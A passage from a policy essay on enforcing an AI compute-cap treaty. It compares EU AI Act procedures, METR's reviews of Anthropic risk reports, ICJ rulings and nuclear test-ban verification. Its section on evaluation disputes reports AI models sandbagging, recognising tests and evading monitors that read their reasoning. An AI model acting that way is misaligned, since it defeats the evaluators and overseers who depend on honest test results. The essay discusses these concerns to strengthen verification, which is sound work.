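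These differences arise largely because Scher and colleagues limit each training run, while the Commission adds up the compute used for each model. Articles II and IV of Scher and colleagues' proposal do not require anyone to add up the compute from successive runs, so a company could pre-train a model with 9.8 × 10²³ FLOP and then do several more runs of just under 10²³ FLOP each.

A run that seems harmless can also exceed the limit on post-training. Suppose a company pre-trains a new model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP and then uses 1.5 × 10²³ to refine it. The total is well below 10²⁴, but the second run exceeds the separate limit for post-training, which the draft defines as "a training run executed after a model's pre-training". Scher and colleagues say in their commentary that they meant this limit for models that existed before the agreement, so a tribunal would have to choose between the wording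 and the stated purpose.

American and Chinese inspectors could prevent some of these disputes by refusing to approve a declared run. The wording would matter most for hidden runs and runs they had approved on incomplete information, but it would also matter when the rules changed. The Director-General may change the compute thresholds immediately, for 30 days, if waiting would create a security risk. A two-week run that was lawful when it started could therefore be over the limit by its fifth day, and Article III has no rule for runs already under way. The technical staff may also authorize exceptions above the main limit for purposes such as medical technology, so a company might claim that an exception covered a large run.

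### Identifying the developer

In the EU, the company responsible for a model, called the provider, is normally the one that develops it, or has someone develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name. If another company trains the model further, the Commission treats that company as a provider when the additional training uses more than a third of the original compute. For example, if the original model took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the second company adds 1.5 × 10²⁵, the addition is a quarter of the original, so the second company is not a provider under this test, even though its own training exceeds the 10²⁵ threshold. The Commission describes the test as indicative and could still consider how much the model had changed.

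A treaty has to specify which state is responsible for a training run. In Scher and colleagues' draft, each party promises not to permit an excessive run by "any entity within its jurisdiction". But a company registered in one country might rent chips in a second from an operator based in a third. All three governments would have some authority over someone involved, and Article IV doesn't specify which of them is responsible or whether they all are. A drafter could make the state where the chips are located responsible for every run on its territory, which would at least give inspectors one government to approach. The company's home state could have a separate duty to stop it from training abroad.

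### Limits based on capability

A limit on what a model can do would avoid most of these accounting disputes. Scher and colleagues would prefer one, but point out that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Checking compliance therefore mostly has to wait until there is a model to test, and by then the violation may already have happened.

It is also harder to agree on a measurement of capability. Once the parties have fixed a counting rule, a training run has a true number of operations, and better logs bring everyone closer to it, but a capability has no such number. Small changes in the wording of a test's instructions can significantly change a model's score, as Scholefield and colleagues report. A and B could also agree on a score and still dispute what it shows, because a model that answers biology questions well cannot necessarily guide a non-expert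 through making a weapon.

The campaign group PauseAI proposes regulating models that developers expect to be more capable than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The group acknowledges that capabilities are hard to predict and that the rule may be hard to enforce. It is also unclear whether a model that is better than GPT-4 at programming but worse at translation would count as more capable.

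The number for a compute limit is hard to choose and keep current. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues compare put their lowest thresholds anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. Because training methods improve, some researchers want to revise the number as often as every couple of months. An agreement could also limit hardware, since a threshold can refer to processing speed as well as total operations, as Koopmanschap and Barten note. Scher and colleagues would require monitoring for any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. At 40 percent utilization and 16-bit precision, a cluster of that size would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors can count chips more easily than operations, but finding a large cluster does not tell them what its owner used it for.

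### The EU procedure

The AI Act uses compute as a trigger and capability as the underlying test. It imposes extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", including evaluating the model, reducing its risks and reporting serious incidents. A model falls into this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the bar rises as AI improves. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP.

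The company must estimate its compute before the main training run begins. If it expects to cross the threshold, it must notify the Commission without delay and within two weeks. The notice must contain the estimate, to two significant figures, and the method used to calculate it. A company that expects to stay below the threshold must keep monitoring its total compute, because later training can take the model over the threshold.

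With its notification, the company may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. It must provide the evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark scores. The Commission considers whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question, which is a demanding standard. It does not accept the argument that the company's safeguards have made the model safe, because the company is required to maintain those safeguards anyway.

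Before rejecting the company's arguments, the Commission must send the company a draft decision, let it respond and give it access to the file. The final decision must include reasons. The extra duties apply while the Commission decides, so the company can't delay them by prolonging the argument. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end. The company must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can then reverse its decision.

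The Commission can also designate a model that the presumption does not cover. It may act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts, but the alert doesn't bind it. The criteria, listed in an annex to the Act, include the model's size and number of users. If a company doesn't notify the Commission that its model has crossed the compute threshold, the Commission can designate the model and fine the company.

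A company may ask for reassessment six months after such a designation under the annex, if it has objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the company must wait another six months before asking again. The changing definition of "most advanced" may help the company, since a leading model can become ordinary within a year.

The company can also challenge the Commission's decision in the EU courts. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, and the Commission's guidelines bind neither the Court nor the companies. Their rules on synthetic data, distillation and the 30 percent margin are therefore the Commission's reading of a short phrase about "cumulative" computation, and the Court could reject any of them.

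The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but left this procedure in place. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (Osborne Clarke, 2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows no changes to the two articles that contain the procedure. The amending law, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), restates that the Commission alone supervises general-purpose models.

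The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, access models, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). Another regulation, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page, entered into force eight days later. It governs how the Commission evaluates models, selects independent experts and conducts proceedings that may lead to a fine.

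The procedure has barely been tested so far. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that does this work, sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the first serious test as one about lab incidents, not classification. No contested designation was publicly known in early December 2026, so there is no ruling yet on how to count compute or how strong a rebuttal must be.

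The procedure also leaves much of the judgment to the companies. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, argues that the AI Office is enforcing rules whose key terms still depend partly on the companies' own criteria. For example, the company chooses the method for estimating compute and judges its accuracy. The Commission can check the result afterwards, but it starts from the company's figure.

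### When the regulated party is a state

A company that wants to sell its models in the EU has to accept the Commission as investigator and first judge, with the EU courts above it. A state is bound by such an arrangement only if it agrees to one in a treaty. The other government in the dispute, B, is also a poor substitute for the Commission, because it has AI companies of its own and may gain commercially if A has to stop.

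The EU's duties also depend on a company placing its model on the market. A model that a government trained for its intelligence service might never reach any market, though it could be the kind of model that worries other governments. A treaty would have to regulate the training itself, as Scher and colleagues propose. If A's government trained the model, A would control the building, the logs and the staff, and could refuse access to all of them on grounds of state secrecy. The Commission can fine a company that refuses to cooperate, but B could not fine A, so a presumption would be even more useful in a treaty than in the EU. If B proved that 2,048 chips had run for 14 days and A refused to release the logs, the treaty could presume that utilization was high enough to cross the limit.

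A state, unlike a company, can also argue that it did not permit an excessive run. Under Article IV of Scher and colleagues' draft, A must not "permit" such a run within its jurisdiction, so A could raise this defense if a company hid the run from A's regulators. The article requires a government that discovers an excessive run to report and halt it, but does not specify how thoroughly the government must look. B might therefore prove that the run was too large but fail to prove that A had broken the treaty. Drafters could prevent this by making each state responsible for any excessive run on its territory, whether or not it knew.

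The consequences of crossing the threshold also differ. In the EU, the model can stay on sale, but its maker takes on more duties. Under a treaty cap, the state is in violation and may face sanctions. If the treaty also borrowed the EU's right of rebuttal, A could admit to exceeding 10²⁴ FLOP and argue that the model was harmless, which would turn a dispute about compute into one about capability. One compromise would be to allow that argument only before training and only for runs the state had declared.

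Definitions are also harder to update in Scher and colleagues' draft. The Commission can revise its guidelines on its own when training methods change, but under the draft, the technical staff propose new definitions and either Council member can veto them. If A were a Council member, it could block a clarification on synthetic data while its own case depended on the answer. Both governments would have more reason to agree on a counting rule before either had a case, because neither would yet know whose companies a strict rule would hurt more.

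## Deciding whether an evaluation was adequate

Accurate logs can establish how much compute a training run used, but not whether the resulting model is safe. Suppose A now concedes that its company exceeded the 10²⁶ FLOP cap and relies on the treaty's exception for adequate safety cases. The company's safety case reports that the model failed every test of whether it could guide a novice through making a pathogen. B replies that the tests were too weak to show that the model lacks this ability.

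Inspectors under some older arms control treaties did not face this kind of argument. Sarin has no civilian use, so finding it largely settles whether there was a violation, whereas the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari write in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that AI inspectors have to judge whether a capability is dangerous rather than whether a substance is present.

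### Grounds for challenging an evaluation

B could start with the choice of tests. A good score means little if the model saw the answers during training. About 34 percent of the tasks (64) in HCAST, a test set built by the evaluation group METR, have public solutions, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. It is unclear how many of these are among the 97 tasks that METR used for its best-known measure of AI progress.

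Tests can also be too easy. Once a model gets nearly everything right, the test no longer shows how far its abilities extend. In February 2026, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. Its tests had become too easy, so the argument depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim.

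Elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out a model's abilities, matters just as much. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in one attempt out of twenty, a tester who allows one attempt will usually record a failure. With fifty independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 92 percent. B could argue that a terrorist would make fifty attempts, and that A's company should have done the same.

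A model might also underperform on purpose. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used an AI system to read the model's written reasoning for signs of this, and judged deliberate underperformance unlikely. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", and METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says the answers made the evaluators more confident that the results were not misleading. B would want some way to check those answers, because they came from the developer.

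Access limits what testers can find. Testers who can use only the finished product, with its safeguards on, may be unable to tell whether the model lacks a piece of information or the safeguards are blocking it. To find out, they may need a version without the safeguards, and perhaps the training records. B would therefore ask which version A's company gave its testers, and whether it refused any of their requests.

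It would also look for signs that the model had detected it was being tested. In November 2026, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which describes the company's tests of the model, reported that the model showed more such signs and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. These findings are worse together than either alone because reading a model's reasoning is one of the main ways to check whether it has detected a test. If a model can evade that monitoring, a transcript that never mentions a test is weaker evidence that the model didn't detect one.

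Developers and evaluators already argue about this. In its March 2026 review of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage work, METR (2026) disagreed with Anthropic mainly because the model's awareness of testing might have weakened the assessment of its behavior. But showing that a model recognized a test does not prove that it behaved differently. B's case would be stronger if testers disguised the same task as ordinary work and got a different result.

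Even if B accepts every result, it can dispute that the results show the system is safe. Britain's AI Security Institute has stated that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues report that the researcher Luca Righetti is more optimistic about negative results, and thinks a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe with respect to that risk. A would quote him, and B would reply that his view assumes a good test. Righetti suggests working backwards from evidence that would convince policymakers, such as a randomized trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon.

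People can also read too much into numbers. METR's "time horizon" rates AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete. One of its main creators complained in a January note published by METR (2026) that many people overstate its precision. For example, a time horizon of ten hours does not mean that a system can work alone for ten hours.

### Procedure and soundness

Each of these challenges can concern procedure or substance. B can argue that A's company did not do what the treaty required, or that the company did everything required and still reached the wrong conclusion.

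| Ground | Did the company follow the agreed procedure? | Was its conclusion sound? |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tests | Did it run every test on the treaty's list? | Do the tests cover the ways this model could cause harm? |
| Elicitation | Did it allow the required attempts, tools and time? | Would more effort have revealed a dangerous ability? |
| Access | Did testers get the promised model version and records? | Did they see enough to support the conclusion? |
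| Awareness of testing | Did the company look for signs of it and report them? | Did awareness change the results? |
| Claim of safety | Does the safety case give reasons for every claim? | Is the remaining risk tolerable? |

A judge can answer the procedural questions far more easily than the questions about soundness, usually by comparing the treaty with the company's records. Judging soundness requires specialists, who do not have settled methods. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too general and imprecise to verify or disprove cleanly. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, wants outside investigators to focus on producing evidence and to publish as much of it as they can. Other scientists could then judge both the conclusion and the evaluators.

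A company can satisfy a purely procedural test by following a bad procedure. A list of tests that was demanding when governments signed the treaty might be useless two years later, but B would have no grounds for complaint as long as A's company had run them all.

A drafter also has to separate the quality of the evidence from the truth of the conclusion. A model may be safe even though its developer has not shown that it is. METR took this position on Anthropic's models in the autumn of 2026.

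### The exchange between METR and Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the risks from its models up to July. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer did not intend) from "very low" to "low". A commentary titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains that Anthropic kept its rating for automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because its best tests had reached their ceiling. The argument on misalignment has eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. Some of the claims support each other. For instance, Anthropic argues that if it has missed a severe flaw, its other defenses would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe. A challenger who disproved one claim would therefore still have to show that the conclusion depended on it.

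Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

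Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

If A's company had filed that report under the treaty, the outcome would depend on the treaty's wording. METR's review would support A if the test were whether the model posed a low risk, but B if the test were whether the company had confidently ruled out misalignment.

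A second disagreement, about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, involved more evidence and much more secrecy. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They did not ask to try the unreleased models.

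In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI significantly helped its research but had not yet doubled its speed. The confidential version was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate there was a speed-up of just below two, and the company thought this more likely too high than too low but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

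On 5 November, METR published its conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the team agreed, but not all. METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up of 1.3 or 3 times. Its main analysis of benchmark scores gave 1.9, and other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4.

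METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If the overall speed-up is 2, then on a simple reading the speed-up from AI alone is about 1.8. A treaty with a threshold of a doubling would have to specify whether to count acceleration from every cause or only from AI, since that could decide the case.

Outsiders cannot check much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, including key intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, so readers at least know where evidence is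 missing. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them as commercially necessary. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR also had a possible conflict of interest to disclose, because one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

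The same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models had posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, in a filing for its planned share listing, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

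Anthropic's policy allows either basis, so the announcement settled that the threshold applied from then on, but not whether Anthropic should have declared it in the summer. Under a treaty that imposed stricter duties from the day a model crossed a threshold, A might have been in breach from the summer until the announcement.

Nobody had the power to rule on that question. METR could publish its opinion but could not order Anthropic to release evidence or correct its report. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, could have requested an external review of the August report but had not done so, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects more generally that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its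 future access to companies. A treaty could at least remove that pressure by giving evaluators a right of access that does not depend on the developer's goodwill.

### Pulp Mills and the duty to assess

Judges without scientific training have ruled on disputed science before. How far they may replace the first decision-maker's assessment with their own is called the standard of review, and two ICJ judgments take different approaches to it. (WTO panels face a similar problem when they review countries' risk assessments.)

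In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010), Argentina complained that Uruguay had authorized two pulp mills on the river between them. Only one was built there, and it opened in November 2007, during the case. A 1975 treaty required each country to inform a joint river commission of projects that might significantly affect the river. The Court held by thirteen votes to one that Uruguay had broken its procedural duties by authorizing the mills before informing the commission and notifying Argentina. But it found by eleven votes to three that Uruguay had not broken its duties to protect the river. The Court held that declaring the procedural breach was a sufficient remedy, and the mill stayed open.

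The judges also held that general international law requires a state to carry out an environmental impact assessment before an industrial project that risks significant harm across a border, particularly to a shared resource. But they found that this law does not specify what the assessment must contain, so each state decides that for itself, taking account of the project's size and likely effects and exercising due diligence. Argentina argued that Uruguay had not properly considered other sites, but the Court was satisfied that the mill's owner had looked at four.

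Both countries submitted large amounts of conflicting data, and the Court weighed it without appointing its own experts. It complained that some scientists had addressed it as counsel instead of as expert witnesses, whom the other side could have questioned. Judges Al-Khasawneh and Simma argued in a joint dissent that the Court could not properly assess such complex evidence without expert help.

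A tribunal that followed this judgment would probably rule for B if the treaty required A's company to file its safety case before the run and the company filed it afterwards. The judgment would help B much less if the treaty merely required "an evaluation". A would then have wide freedom to choose the tests, and B might have to show that the evaluation fell short of due diligence. Drafters who want to require more have to specify the evaluation's minimum contents in the treaty or an annex, including the model version, the number of attempts and the help that volunteers receive.

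The comparison with the river dispute is limited. Argentina could take its own water samples downstream, whereas B would need A's permission to test A's model. Chemists broadly agree on how to measure phosphorus, but there is no equally settled method for measuring whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen. By 2010, states had been carrying out environmental assessments for decades, which helped the Court find a general duty to do so. States have no comparable history of evaluating AI models, so B would need to find a duty to evaluate them in the treaty itself.

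### Whaling and reasonable design

The Court went further into the science in *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014). The international whaling convention lets governments issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", and Japan relied on this exception for its JARPA II programme. Australia argued that the programme was commercial whaling in disguise. The judges asked whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated aims, without trying to define scientific research or decide whether Japan's science was good.

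Japan lost by twelve votes to four, largely because of its own records. It planned to kill about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks a year, but in seven seasons it killed only 18 fin whales and no humpbacks. The minke catch fell from 853 in the first season to 103 in 2012–13. Japan blamed much of the shortfall on protesters, but it kept the same aims and targets, which made it hard to believe that the research needed so many whales. The Court found no evidence that Japan had studied whether non-lethal methods could replace some of the killing. After killing about 3,600 minke whales, Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers, which used data from nine of the whales. Japan's own expert witness accepted that its scientists had not always explained clearly how they chose the sample sizes.

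A tribunal could ask the same kinds of questions about an AI evaluation. Suppose A's company planned to test whether 200 volunteers could work through a pathogen protocol with the model's help, but recruited only 12 and gave each of them an hour. It never considered testing a version without safeguards, and it cannot explain why it chose an hour. The tribunal could find that this was an unreasonable way to show that the model is safe, without having to decide whether it is dangerous. The whaling test is therefore more useful to B than a checklist, because it can expose a weak evaluation that met every formal requirement.

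Judge Owada objected in his dissent that even this went too far, because the convention contained no such test of reasonableness and assessing the programme's scientific merits was a job for the whaling commission's Scientific Committee. A could make the same objection if the AI treaty had its own technical body, unless the treaty expressly let the tribunal review that body's work.

The test also has a loophole if the party under review chooses the evaluation's aims. A's company could say it only wanted to find out whether the model gives dangerous answers to ordinary users. A small evaluation with the safeguards on might be reasonable for that aim, but it would reveal little about what a skilled attacker could get from the model. The treaty should therefore state what an evaluation has to establish, and leave the tribunal to judge whether the design was reasonable for that purpose.

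Awareness of testing is harder to fit into the comparison with whaling research, because a model may answer differently if it can distinguish a test from ordinary use, while a whale's stomach contents are not affected in this way. An evaluation with a sensible design and a large sample could therefore still give a false result. A tribunal could judge the company's conduct by asking whether it took reasonable steps to detect this problem, but finding that it did would not prove the model safe.

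The Court could also compare Japan's targets with its catches because Japan had reported both. If A redacted its evaluation as heavily as Anthropic redacted METR's assessment, a tribunal might have no plan to compare with the results. The tribunal also could not count on hearing a second case. In 2015 Japan excluded disputes over living resources of the sea from its acceptance of the ICJ's jurisdiction.

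Both judgments came almost four years after the applicant filed its case. An AI company would probably have replaced the disputed model several times by then. A ruling on the original evaluation would help B only if the company still used the same methods.

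## Leaving the decision to the parties, as arms control treaties do

Under arms control treaties, accusations of cheating rarely go to a court. The member governments discuss them among themselves, and any finding on compliance usually comes from a council of governments or from the accuser alone. The closest precedent for a dispute over a cap on training compute is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1974. It banned underground nuclear weapon tests with a yield (the energy released) above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. As with a compute cap, the limit was a single number, and each government had to estimate from a distance whether the other had exceeded it.

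The 150-kiloton limit came out of a political bargain. The US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons and President Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, but Secretary of State Henry Kissinger raised the figure to 150 after the Secretary of Defense insisted on it, as van der Vink and Paine recount in *The Politics of Verification* (1993). Seismic stations outside the Soviet Union could have monitored any of the three limits.

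### Estimating the yield of an explosion

An underground explosion sends seismic waves through the Earth, as an earthquake does. Stations in other countries recorded the first waves to arrive, and seismologists used their amplitude to calculate a magnitude. They then worked out the yield from a formula of this form:

magnitude = a + b × log₁₀(yield) + site correction

The United States derived the constants a and b from its own tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, explains why Soviet tests needed a correction. Hot rock deep beneath Nevada absorbs much of an explosion's seismic energy, while the cold, solid rock beneath the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits it well. A Soviet explosion therefore produced a larger magnitude than an American one of the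 same yield. American scientists had known about the problem since the 1960s, when the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton test in Alaska.

Because the scale is logarithmic, a small error in the correction has a large effect on the estimated yield. The US government kept its constants secret, but if b were 0.75 and a Soviet test produced a magnitude 0.35 higher than an equal test in Nevada, a 150-kiloton Soviet test would appear to be about 440 kilotons without any correction. With half the necessary correction, it would appear to be about 257 kilotons.

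The United States used roughly half the correction that the data suggested. According to van der Vink and Paine, the scientific panel advising the Air Force's monitoring center agreed unanimously in 1977 that a correction was necessary, but recommended only about half because it wanted to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test. This made a missed violation less likely but a false accusation more likely. By choosing a number in a formula, the panel had in effect decided who should bear the burden of proof. State B would face a similar choice when it assumed a utilization rate for the chips in A's data center.

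Even with a perfect correction, individual estimates would have varied. US officials described the uncertainty as a "factor of two", meaning that 95 percent of estimates for a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. If a country tested exactly at the 150-kiloton limit, about half its tests would appear to exceed it. The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests could have central estimates above the limit, depending on the method. By the same methods, about as many American tests appeared to exceed it.

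Random error of this kind did not make cheating safe. A 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of appearing to be 150 kilotons or less, and the chance that three such tests would all do so was about one in 64,000. An error in the site correction was more dangerous because it affected every test in the same direction, and a government that knew about it could have exploited it. Similarly, if B always underestimated the utilization of A's chips, A could exceed the compute cap on every run.

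The two governments had also agreed that one or two "slight, unintended breaches" a year would not count as violations, since designers could not predict a weapon's yield exactly, but nobody defined "slight". The Office of Technology Assessment compared the problem to enforcing a speed limit and suggested that anyone would need an estimate of about 180 to 190 kilotons to conclude that a violation was likely.

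### What Washington alleged

Both governments observed the limit from March 1976, although neither ratified the treaty until 1990. The Carter administration protested privately about tests that appeared too large, and Moscow rejected the claims. After the United States adopted its partial correction, many of the apparent violations disappeared. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* accused Carter of introducing the correction to avoid challenging the Soviet Union, and argued that Soviet tests soon appeared to be twice the limit again. The geology justified a correction, but the accusation shows why a treaty should fix the method of calculation before there are any results, since anyone who changes it later will seem to be choosing the verdict.

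President Reagan made the charge formal in a January 1984 report to Congress (summary in Reagan Library 1984). His administration acknowledged that the evidence was ambiguous and that it was "unable to reach a definitive conclusion", but still found a "likely violation". It repeated the charge for years. In June 1988 the director of the US arms control agency told Congress that the government aimed to verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt, and considered a violation likely because it could not yet do so. That reasoning required the Soviet Union to remove a doubt that came largely from an American formula.

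Hafemeister (2005), who was the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing in 1987, describes in *Presidential Report to the Congress* how officials in Washington disagreed about the accusation. The arms control agency, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the office of the Secretary of Defense thought the Soviet Union had probably violated the treaty, but the State Department, the Energy Department and the CIA did not. Reagan broke the tie in favor of the accusation.

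The dispute was also about whether to ban testing altogether. Van der Vink and Paine argue that the agencies judging whether limits could be verified opposed stricter limits, and so had a reason to exaggerate the uncertainty. *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) also concluded that the charges of cheating were wrong, and blamed a failure to account properly for the geology. But these critics belonged to a small circle. Van der Vink directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study, Evernden took part in its workshops, and Paine worked for an environmental group that had placed its own seismic stations in the Soviet Union. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected experts would have been. An AI treaty would have the same difficulty, because few people know how to audit a large training run and many of them have worked for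 the developers.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

Reagan wanted to replace seismic estimates with CORRTEX, a technique that required access to the test site. Technicians lowered a cable into a hole about ten meters from the bomb. The explosion's shock wave crushed the cable from one end, and how fast it shortened indicated the yield. The administration put the uncertainty at a factor of 1.3 for explosions above 50 kilotons in rock it had experience with.

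In 1988 the two governments tried both approaches on the same explosions. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, weapons scientists from each side visited the other's test site, and both teams measured one test in Nevada in August and one in Kazakhstan in September.

The Nevada result was awkward for Washington. Van der Vink and Paine report that CORRTEX gave a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons, over the 150-kiloton limit, while Soviet seismologists estimated 140 from a distance. American officials insisted that the true yield was below the limit. They may well have been right, because the excess was within the technique's normal error, but they had not made the same allowance for Soviet tests.

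In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, Sykes and Ekstrom (1989) calculated from seismic waves that the test in Kazakhstan had a yield of 113 kilotons, very close to the on-site measurements. They concluded that this match supported earlier findings of Soviet compliance. One explosion could not directly establish the size of all the previous ones, but it gave both governments a known yield to check the correction for the Soviet site. In 1990 President George H. W. Bush dropped the charge of likely violations, and the Senate approved the treaty that September.

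Calibration could have happened much sooner. The original treaty called for each side to give the other data on two tests from each geologically distinct area, but only after ratification. The Senate delayed approving it partly because senators doubted that the United States could measure Soviet tests accurately. As a result, the exchange that would have improved the measurements did not take place until June 1988.

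An AI treaty should therefore schedule calibration before it enters into force. A could let B's inspectors meter a training run of known size, and B could compare the result with its own estimate from power use and chip deliveries. They would have to repeat the exercise often because new chips and software change utilization, whereas the geology in Kazakhstan stays the same. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) also recommends joint testing before governments settle into treaty positions. It cites the scientists who developed the monitoring system for the later comprehensive test ban. Their work took two decades, and AI monitoring would need much shorter cycles.

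Even with better measurement, the parties would still have to decide how much accuracy to require. In 1974 American officials considered a factor of two good enough. Once CORRTEX was available, they began to demand a factor of 1.3, and the Office of Technology Assessment noted that many people thought the officials had chosen the standard to fit the new technique. Daley gives an earlier example from 1963, when Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a comprehensive test ban and Washington wanted seven. Those figures reflected how much uncertainty each government would accept and did not come from seismologists.

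Scher and colleagues hope that a numerical cap will prevent disputes, and the history partly supports them. Nobody in the 1980s disputed the meaning of "kiloton", but the cap did not resolve the argument over the site correction. A numerical cap narrows disputes, but someone still has to decide the questions that remain.

### Commissions that could discuss but not rule

The United States and the Soviet Union set up the Standing Consultative Commission in 1972, alongside their first agreements on strategic weapons, where they could discuss accusations of violations. The Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty of 1976 (text at the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library) provided for a Joint Consultative Commission for consultations and inquiries. Later treaties created similar bodies, including one under the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) that brought together diplomats, military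 officers and technical experts several times a year, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024). The START body met in confidence and decided by consensus, so it could not find either government in violation without that government's agreement.

These commissions were good at solving practical problems. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles prohibited moving missiles on their launchers between most sites, but the Soviet Union reported nearly 200 such movements. Hafemeister records that the Soviet Union changed its practice after discussions in the treaty's Special Verification Commission. The American and Soviet delegations didn't need to agree on who had been at fault. Confidentiality probably helped, because a government could correct a mistake without admitting it in public.

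Consultative commissions were much less useful when a government insisted it had done nothing wrong. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward, but allowed radars for tracking satellites anywhere. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union began building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia, and called it a satellite tracker. The United States concluded the radar was almost certainly a violation. The Standing Consultative Commission could not choose between the two explanations, and the Soviet Union did not admit the violation until 1989.

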